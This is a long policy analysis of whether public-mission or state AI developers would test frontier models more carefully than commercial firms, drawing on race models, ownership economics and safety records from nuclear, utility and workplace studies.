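# Public mission versus commercial incentives in frontier AI development

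## The claim that a public mission would make AI development safer

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, and they are built by companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both began with promises to develop AI for the good of humanity, and both now raise money from investors in sums that few firms in any industry have matched. Some writers and politicians think the money is itself a hazard. They argue that a company that must please customers and shareholders will release its systems too early and test them too little, and that a public agency or national laboratory with a stated mission would do better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's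 *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

The claim bundles together four propositions, which need different evidence:

1. Commercial incentives cause safety shortcuts, meaning testing, security or safeguards that a developer cuts or postpones to meet a date or match a rival.
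2. A public-mission developer would lack those incentives. Such a developer is a state agency, national laboratory or similar body that builds AI for a stated public purpose and does not depend on sales.
3. It would not acquire other incentives that do the same damage.
4. It could withhold its models, which means finishing a model and then not releasing it, or releasing it only to selected users. It could also refuse to release open weights, the published parameters that let anyone download, run and alter a model.

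A body with no sales has no revenue target, more or less by definition. The rest of the claim is empirical, and a person can accept one part while rejecting another. Someone may believe that companies cut corners for money and still expect a president to want the model finished before an election. Both cases involve pressure to ship, which is a commercial or political demand to release or use a system before its developers judge it ready. Public ownership helps only if it lowers the total pressure from all sources.

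Developers also use their own models in-house, including to build the next one. Withholding a model from customers does not stop this internal use or remove whatever risks it carries.

### Profit and racing

The commercial incentives at issue are revenue targets, investor expectations, product launch cycles and engagement metrics. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose by about half over the previous quarter, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss also grew, to $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The company was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in, and a firm in that position has to keep persuading investors, who can change their minds within weeks. OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then scaled back its plans as AI shares fell,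 and in early November closed a first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

A product launch cycle is the schedule of releases that a company keeps up to hold its customers. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders explain that this cycle is so fast because a frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. If they are right, every extra month of testing shortens the already brief period in which the model can earn back its cost. An engagement metric, such as daily users or approving clicks, measures how much or how often people use a product. OpenAI told its investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT and that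 they make up 8.5 percent of its weekly users, as Interfax-Ukraine also reported. The other roughly one billion users don't pay, but their habits still matter to the company's prospects.

Racing differs from seeking profit in that it means hurrying development because a rival may get there first, whether or not money is the prize. Companies usually do both at once, but either can happen without the other. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* quotes the department's chief digital and AI officer justifying them by the need to maintain "strategic advantage over our adversaries". The department had no product to sell and was hurrying because of a rival. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes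 the opposite case in American communications in the last century, where regulators shielded regional and national monopolies from competition. Those companies made money without having to race a rival, and according to Thierer their markets stagnated.

The distinction matters because taking away sales removes the profit motive and may leave the rival exactly where it was.

### Who owns frontier AI at the end of 2026

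Private shareholders own almost all frontier AI developers. Google and Meta develop their models inside large listed companies. Elon Musk's xAI has merged with his rocket company SpaceX (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026), which listed in June. Anthropic listed on 19 November, the first company devoted to frontier AI to do so. It raised $81.3 billion and was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). OpenAI remains private and may list in 2027. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) puts the stake of its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, though later funding rounds may have diluted both. Only the Foundation appoints the board. In China, DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion funding round in October. The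 public sector's share is tiny. Schneier and Sanders name Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that run public AI laboratories, and a few non-profit institutes, such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, have trained smaller models.

Anthropic is hard to classify as either mission-driven or commercial. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity," according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company thought this legal form was too weak because it permits directors to balance these interests but makes them accountable only to stockholders, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic therefore added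 an independent trust of five people, built on a special class of shares. It is unknown whether this structure can hold up under a stock-market listing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance could lead some investors to discount the stock. Whatever its stated purpose, Anthropic also needs enormous sales to meet its computing commitments, which *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) puts at nearly $900 billion. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to prospectus figures reported in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

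OpenAI's arrangement has a similar tension. The Foundation controls the company, but its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. A non-profit whose wealth is largely one company's shares has its own reason to want the company to grow.

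Ownership also does not reliably show who makes the decisions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalization as a continuum from mandatory reporting, through government say over releases, to outright seizure. It argues that American laboratories remain privately owned but increasingly operate like regulated strategic infrastructure, and that Beijing has little need to seize its firms because it steers them through procurement, model registration and access to computing. If that is right, a government could gain the power to withhold a model without owning its developer, so some of what people want from a public developer may be achievable without one.

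### The positions

Schneier and Sanders offer the most practical version of the public option. They observe that OpenAI and then Anthropic were founded by people who feared what corporations would do with AI, and that each became the kind of corporation its founders had feared. They argue that "the problem isn't the people or the products, it's the system." They would wait for the market to reject the companies and then convert them into public agencies in two parts. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, which already manages $200 billion of research and development. The data centres would become a locally or regionally owned utility with strict rules on fees. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and salaries would follow those of the civil service. Because the agencies would cooperate on science instead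 of competing, they could stop duplicating each other's giant training runs, and they could aim at useful systems instead of AGI.

This is a strong argument that good intentions do not survive market pressure. It rests on two companies, but they are the two that matter most, and their founders had strong reasons to resist that pressure. The argument is weaker where it assumes that a body under Congress would face gentler pressures. Schneier and Sanders want public models to be "open, transparent and responsive to the demands of the public", but a public that wants access to the best model would also press for its release. Their proposal also depends on a collapse that has not happened. Three months after they wrote, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first asked.

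Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to nationalize AI companies rather than wait for the market. He set out a legal route in his newsletter at Thanksgiving 2025 and returned to the case in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) and *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). His strongest argument starts from industry leaders' own claims that AI is comparable to the atomic bomb and vital to national security. If they mean it, he argues, a handful of billionaires should not control the technology, and if they don't, they are inflating a bubble and the public should not pay when it bursts. He also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and kept working there, as an example of how private ownership distorts people's judgement.

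Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president commandeer goods, services and infrastructure for national security. Forever Wars acknowledges the Act's limits. The Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress let the power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman hopes that contract prices just short of confiscation, together with receivership for insolvent firms, would achieve most of the same result, and he wants the owners to receive nothing. He assumes that the danger comes from the owners' private interest and that a democratic state would want something different. But his proposal works through the Defense Department, and the 2025 essay imagines the military in operational control of the data centres. That would remove the investors but continue the race under the institution whose motive was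 strategic advantage.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if all Western work on AGI merged into a single project. They focus on the number of developers much more than on who owns them. The extreme form of such a merger is a state monopoly, in which one government-controlled project is the only lawful frontier developer in a country. They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps by less than it first appears, because regulation could also temper the race and teams within one project can still compete. Rivalry also has benefits, because it gives companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research, and to build safer products insofar as customers want them and can tell the difference.

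Hadshar and Davidson find that centralising Western AI development could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the dangerous moment. But China might respond by centralising too, or by trying harder to steal the model. And if beating China was the reason for the merger, a pause would be harder to defend politically even with time to spare. They therefore accept that a developer can race without a profit motive. They worry most about concentrated power. A project with no competitors has little incentive to sell its best systems, and a small group that kept sole access to them could use them to seize permanent control. Supporters of the public-mission claim count this weak incentive to sell as a benefit, but Hadshar and Davidson treat it as the main danger. They conclude only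 tentatively against centralisation. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, below 10 percent, and they grant that a higher estimate could reverse their conclusion.

Writing in June 2026, Thierer argues firmly that public owners have incentives of their own and that these are worse than commercial ones. He says government agencies become responsible for the health of the firms they oversee and end up protecting them, while the firms learn to please politicians. He relies most on Alfred Kahn, the economist whom Jimmy Carter put in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and prices. Kahn found the board so captive to the airlines that he helped abolish it. Thierer also cites the Trump administration's use of a special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant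 in Illinois. He expects similar interference with what AI models are allowed to output.

The steel case shows that public control can override profit, as supporters of a public developer want, but also that politics can easily substitute a different goal. Thierer's case is incomplete as an argument about safety because he treats slower innovation as a drawback throughout. A reader who thinks frontier AI is moving too fast to be safe would see some of that slowness as a benefit.

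A different proposal is for governments to take stakes in the companies, as in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent (Kalash 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Shared ownership might spread the gains more fairly, but the commercial incentives would remain, and the government would have its own interest in higher revenue because its budget would depend partly on AI profits.

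### The evidence available

Economists have modeled how profit and rivalry affect a developer's spending on safety. Researchers can also compare the safety records of public and private owners in other hazardous industries. Internal documents, published policies and incident reports record what AI companies did under pressure from deadlines or competitors, and accounts of their spending show how much effort goes into products. Evidence about public bodies comes from the histories of large physics projects, health agencies in emergencies, and governments that used AI on their own deadlines.

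All of this evidence is indirect because no public body has built a frontier model. Schneier and Sanders themselves call frontier AI "a glaring gap" in what Congress funds. The economic models depend on their makers' assumptions about a public developer's goals. The evidence from hazardous industries mostly concerns technologies that engineers understand far better than anyone understands a frontier model. The AI companies' records, however damning, can't be compared with the record of a public laboratory that faced the same choice, because there isn't one.

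## What economic models say about profit, rivalry and safety

Because there is no public laboratory to compare with the companies, economists and philosophers have turned to models. They write down what a developer stands to gain and lose, change one incentive, and work out how the developer's choices change. This method can separate the effects of pressures that real companies face all at once.

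### A race in which nobody earns anything

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race, and the model does not include money. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

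Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of the n teams cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ is the range of capabilities. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, where e is the level of enmity. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and such a win is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. When safety is incomplete, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as µ rises, because cutting safety improves a team's odds less when capabilities vary more widely.

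Armstrong and colleagues repeated the exercise for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

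Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but lowers it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ = 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats four others.

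These formulas don't include revenue, investors or owners, so five government ministries with the same enmity would run the same risks as five companies. Profit might be one reason a company's e is high, since losing the market means losing income, but national rivalry or a scientist's wish to be first would enter the model in the same way. In the model, replacing companies with public laboratories reduces the risk only if it lowers e or n.

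A merger lowers n, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. However, this gives only weak support to the case for a state monopoly. A lone team in this model chooses complete safety, but only because the sole drawback of safety there is falling behind rivals. The model leaves out budgets, deadlines and every other reason a developer without rivals might have to skimp on safety.

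### Profit-seekers who slow down, and states that race

Even if racing doesn't require profit, profit-seeking could still lead to racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a pause to a sprint, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

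Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, meaning situations in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium. The profit motive encourages restraint because a disaster would destroy future profits, and the effect is stronger for patient firms, which put more weight on those profits. This suggests that impatient investors are a bigger problem than investors in general.

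Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information raises the danger, because teams in their model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching and reacting, so each can punish the other for speeding up.

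A simpler game has the same three zones. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules, which come from Domingos and Han. Safe work moves a company forward one step per round, and unsafe work moves it one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and a company that has worked unsafely may lose everything it earned, including the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares companies that are always safe with companies that are always unsafe. Against a safe rival, an unsafe company expects 121.6 points before allowing for the risk of ruin, while two safe companies expect 59 each. Unsafe work against a safe rival therefore earns more on average unless the chance of ruin exceeds about 51.5 percent. Safety is the sole equilibrium only above 92 percent. The risk of ruin must be very high before a company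 has reason to work safely, although the exact figures depend on the prize and step sizes in the game.

Other economists model states instead of firms. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state cares about its power relative to an opponent, and a "rivalry coefficient" measures how much. If safety work slows the growth of capability, any positive coefficient gives each state a reason to cut safety towards the minimum, because a state that pauses alone falls behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a two-player race, between the United States and China, though it treats the two as identical and acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. If so, two governments that feared disaster enough could restrain themselves,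 as two firms could.

### Ownership with no race at all

The classic economic argument for public ownership rests on the limits of contracts and doesn't involve rivalry. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, using a prison as their main case. No contract can specify everything that matters about quality, so the person running the prison can put effort into cutting costs in ways that harm quality without breaching the contract. That person can also put effort into improving quality. Whoever owns the prison decides whether either kind of change goes ahead.

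Suppose a cost cut saves $100 and does $80 of damage. A private contractor needs nobody's permission, keeps the whole $100 and bears none of the damage. A public manager needs the government's approval, and the two bargain over society's net gain of $20. The manager gets at most $10, and less if the government could carry out the idea with someone else in the job. If an improvement is instead worth $100 after its costs, the contractor has to persuade the government to pay for it and ends up with $50. The public manager also gets at most $50, and usually less, because the government can replace the manager and keep part of the idea.

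In the general version, c is the saving from a cut, b the damage to quality and β the net value of an improvement. A prime mark means the gain or loss from a little more effort, which itself costs 1. The share of an idea's value that needs the public manager in person is λ, a number between 0 and 1. Each party keeps working until these conditions hold:

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
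|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ(c′ − b′)/2 = 1 | λβ′/2 = 1 |

The contractor ignores the damage that cost cuts do to quality, and so cuts too much. The public manager puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is always cheaper, but quality may be higher or lower. Public ownership is clearly better when the damage from cuts nearly cancels the savings, provided that improvements matter little or public employees have about as much reason to make them as a contractor.

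Frontier AI probably meets the first condition, because a contract can require a developer to run a safety test but can hardly require the testers to look hard for problems. It is less clear that frontier AI meets the proviso. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so safety depends on new ideas, and the public manager has the weakest incentive to look for them.

Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers but public armed forces. Private firms suit weapons production because the buyer can specify performance and innovation matters a great deal. Armed forces should be public because a private owner of nuclear weapons could hold the country to ransom. A government can dismiss a general on suspicion, but it would have to wait for a contractor to break the contract before removing it. A frontier model partly resembles both cases, because it depends on innovation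 and could also be a source of power over the state.

These conclusions assume that officials want what the public wants. When Hart and colleagues drop that assumption, officials who take bribes privatise too much, while those who reward supporters with jobs keep too much in public hands. Hart and colleagues also warn against confusing ownership with competition, since a government can run several competing enterprises and a private firm can be a monopoly. The private contractor in their model cuts corners to make more money even when it has no competitors, so ending a race would not fix every problem with private ownership.

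### Effort goes where the measurements are

Nobody can write quality into the contractor's contract, and a related problem arises inside any organisation that rewards its staff for results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, may draw their effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

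Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily see whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If every hour spent on speed is an hour not spent on care, any bonus for speed leads the builder to spend no time on care. If the job is worthless without care, the owner does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus. The fixed fee works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly. The case for a fixed fee is weaker if effort on one task makes the other easier, because a reward for the measured task then benefits both.

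An AI developer can easily track release dates, revenue and benchmark scores, but not how thoroughly its staff have searched for hidden dangers. Bonuses tied to the easily measured results would probably draw effort away from that search, unless the same work served both. Either a public laboratory or a company could avoid this by paying fixed salaries. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains in which franchise holders kept at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned branches typically received no explicit incentive pay. A public laboratory that sells nothing would still have the problem if its ministry promoted the director for meeting a launch date. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that either kind of owner could put measurable and unmeasurable work into separate jobs. For an AI developer, that would mean a safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launches.

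### When customers and courts reward safety

Companies can also profit directly from taking care. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, sets out the conditions for this. Customers must prefer safer products and be able to recognise them. Companies must know how safe their own products are and expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. Under those conditions, a company that sells an unsafe product loses sales and damages its reputation, and lawsuits and regulation supply some of the incentive that the market does not. Hart and colleagues agree that private supply can be ideal when buyers can judge quality and choose among competing sellers.

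Askell and colleagues think these conditions hold only weakly for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and its makers don't fully understand it, so an overconfident company may spend too little on safety without meaning to. Many of the people harmed may never have bought the product. A large enough disaster would cost more than the company or its insurer could pay, so the company has little financial reason to consider losses beyond that point. If progress came in a sudden leap, customers and courts might have no time to react.

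Competition then makes the problem worse. A company that cuts back on safety to move faster pushes its rivals down the ranking, so they cut back too, though each would prefer that nobody had. Askell and colleagues ask why this doesn't happen in every industry that rewards speed, using drug-making as their example. Drug companies also gain by getting to market early, but regulation, liability and market pressure together keep safety from falling below a level that most people accept. This matters for the public-mission claim because it means safety can improve while profit and rivalry both remain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for more than a minimum level of safety and speaks of a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

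Askell and colleagues also note that a company certain to remain alone in its market would still have some market incentive to be safe, but probably less than when it had competitors. They treat firms as pure profit-seekers only to examine the worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can lead them to become so.

### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation can hold all these pressures at once. The numbers are invented, and the units of money are arbitrary. A developer has a finished model and must choose how many months, t, of extra testing to do before releasing it. It picks the t that makes this total cost as small as possible:

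φ·L·p·e^(−kt) + (r + v)·t

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, rather than enmity as in the first model. L is the harm if something goes wrong, and p is the chance of that harm without extra testing. Testing reduces that chance at a rate k. The developer bears a share φ of the harm. For each month of delay, it loses r in revenue and v in ground to a rival.

The developer should keep testing until one more month costs as much as it saves. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives k·φ·L·p·e^(−kt) = r + v, and so

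t* = (1/k) · ln(k·p·φ·L / (r + v))

If that is negative, the developer does no extra testing. With k = 0.5, p = 0.1 and L = 1000, the results are:

| Developer | φ | r | v | Months of testing | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with customers and a rival | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 2% |
| Company with a rival but no revenue at stake | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Company with customers but no rival | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4.6 | 1% |
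| State in an intense race | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1.8 | 4% |
| Company that bears a fifth of the harm | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

Liability, rivalry and ownership enter the model separately. Liability law raises φ, and an agreement with the rival lowers v. A secure lead might also lower v, since Forethought expects a country with a bigger lead to have less reason to race. Public ownership reduces r to zero, but a government that takes over a company may raise v if it cares more about the rival than the shareholders did. With these numbers, the state tests for longer than the first company only if its v is below 10.

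If courts made the last company in the table bear all the harm, it would test for 3.2 months. If a public body took it over and the only change was that r fell to zero, it would test for 1.4 months. Liability leads to longer testing in this example, but different numbers could easily reverse that result.

The table also sets the state's φ at a generous 1, as if the state bore every loss its citizens suffered. A minister who expects to leave office before the harm appears may bear very little of it, and foreigners who are harmed don't vote. If the state's φ were 0.5, it would test for less than two weeks.

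### The missing numbers

Nobody knows how large r, v and φ really are. Even r is hard to find in published accounts, because it is the extra income from releasing the new model a month sooner. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion a quarter would overstate it, because most customers would presumably go on paying for the existing model. The size of v depends on how much executives or ministers fear a rival, and on how long the rival chooses to test. Estimating φ requires knowing how courts will treat harms that have no precedent and how much a bankrupt developer could pay.

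*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. In this model, racing laboratories get there in 18 months. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan attributes roughly 65 percent of that difference to the contest for first place, which corresponds to v, and the rest to each laboratory's disregard for the risk it imposes on the others, which corresponds to a low φ. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the contest's share drops to 44 percent.

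These figures are not measurements. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would put half their computing power into research, which means the contest accounts for everything the other forces leave unexplained. The laboratories' payoffs do not include customer revenue, so the model has no r and cannot show how much would change if sales disappeared.

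Gan's comparison of remedies is more informative because it applies them all to the same scenario. In that scenario, requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent, because they all keep racing. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. If Gan is right, a public developer that gave up sales and tested carefully would remove only a modest part of the danger if its rivals carried on as before.

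## Public and private ownership compared in other hazardous industries

Accident records from power stations, factories and nursing homes have given economists evidence of how large these incentives are in practice, which theoretical models can't provide. Few of their studies compare governments with companies directly. More often they follow private firms through a change of owner or a period of investor pressure, so they show how the profit motive affects safety under various conditions, but not what a government owner would have done instead.

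### Governments that break the rules

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, did make the direct comparison, using public and private facilities that do the same job under the same American laws. For the Clean Air Act they took 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals and followed them from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act they took 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013, and governments owned 89 percent of those. They adjusted for the type of facility, its past violations, its state, and the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county, among other things. These were the gaps that remained:

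| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the air law in a year | 9% more likely |
| A serious or persistent breach of the air law | 20% more likely |
| Contaminated or improperly treated water | 14% more violations |
| Missed water tests and failures to report | 29% more violations |
| Any punishment after breaking the air law | about 1% less likely |
| A fine after breaking the air law | about 20% less likely |
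| Formal action after breaking the water law | about 3 percentage points less likely |

All four gaps in violations are statistically significant, but the only significant gap in penalties is in fines. The absolute differences are modest. About 11 percent of the plants and hospitals broke the air law in a typical year, so a 9 percent increase means roughly one more offender per hundred facilities.

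The gap in violations is widest for testing and reporting. A utility can deliver contaminated water because its river is dirty, but a missed test is nearly always management's fault, so Konisky and Teodoro regard missed tests as the better sign of how ownership affects behaviour. This gap is also the most relevant result for AI, because a developer's safety depends heavily on tests it runs on its own models.

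Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to the politics of public bodies. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to win political support for higher charges. Penalties also work less well on public bodies. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and closure is rarely a realistic threat. The Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy for polluting, for example. Public bodies can also bypass the regulator by appealing to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost repeatedly to environmental regulators and in court over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

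This study has limits. It compares different facilities instead of following the same ones through a change of owner, and public hospitals and utilities may serve places that private firms avoid. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air-pollution sample to every kind of large facility, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water utilities by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

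The public owners were also mostly local governments, which ran 302 of the 346 public power plants and about 95 percent of the public water utilities. A town that can't afford new filters doesn't much resemble a national AI laboratory with a budget of billions, so the finding about violations may not apply to such a laboratory. The finding about penalties is more likely to apply, because a national laboratory would have far more powerful political allies than a town's water department.

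### Nuclear plants with more to gain from running

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) studied what happened when reactor owners gained a stronger profit motive. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Most of the sellers were already private, so the sales changed how owners earned their profit but seldom moved reactors from public to private ownership. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) explains that a monopoly under price regulation can earn a set return on the capital it has prudently invested, however efficiently it runs its plants. After the sales, income depended on how much power a reactor produced.

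Hausman compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that weren't. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects the whole industry. She looked at unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions, and workers' exposure to radiation. Each measure improved after the sales, although the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Electricity generation at these plants rose by 10 percentage points over the same period, which one might have expected to cause more accidents.

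Her explanation is that an unsafe event can shut a reactor down for a long time. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so the new owners lost a large profit each day a reactor was shut down, which gave them a reason to improve maintenance.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors of method and data, they found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant if they ended the data before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in the same journal in *Comment* (2019). The improvement is therefore in doubt, but Lei and Tsai didn't find the decline in safety that opponents of the sales had feared.

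Outside scrutiny may matter more than the owner's incentives. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), American reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later reported fewer safety events, even after adjustment for many other factors. These longer reviews are the closest parallel in the nuclear record to extra testing before an AI release. The finding is a correlation, however, and the plants with longer reviews could have been safer for some other reason.

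Incident counts also depend on honest reporting. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear* uses incidents that French plant managers declared to the safety authority, and it warns that managers who detect an incident may have personal reasons, including pay, not to report it. State-controlled EDF owns France's nuclear stations, so public ownership doesn't remove this problem.

### Investors who want results this quarter

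A listed company's shares can fall sharply when it misses stock-market analysts' profit forecasts. eBay's shares fell by 22 percent after it missed a forecast for late 2004 by one cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether managers anxious to avoid such a fall let safety decline. Their sample contained 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 American firms and excluded finance and regulated industries, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

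About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat their earnings forecast, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the two researchers' own account, puts the difference at roughly 12 percent. Among the firms that just reached the forecast, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where employees produced more. Firms that beat their forecasts comfortably did not have more injuries, though they should have if busy periods were raising both injuries and profits without any pressure from investors.

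The effect was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise the cost of workers' compensation, and at firms with large government contracts. Governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records, so a public buyer can make a private company more careful without owning it.

Attention from investors can coincide with better safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, and managers at those firms are more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. Analysts may improve safety by asking about accidents, but worsen it when managers are trying to meet their profit forecasts. In coal mines, the effect of a stock-market listing looks clearly bad. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety worsened under listed owners, mainly in mines whose productivity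 rose most and in those whose previous private owners had stronger ties to the local community.

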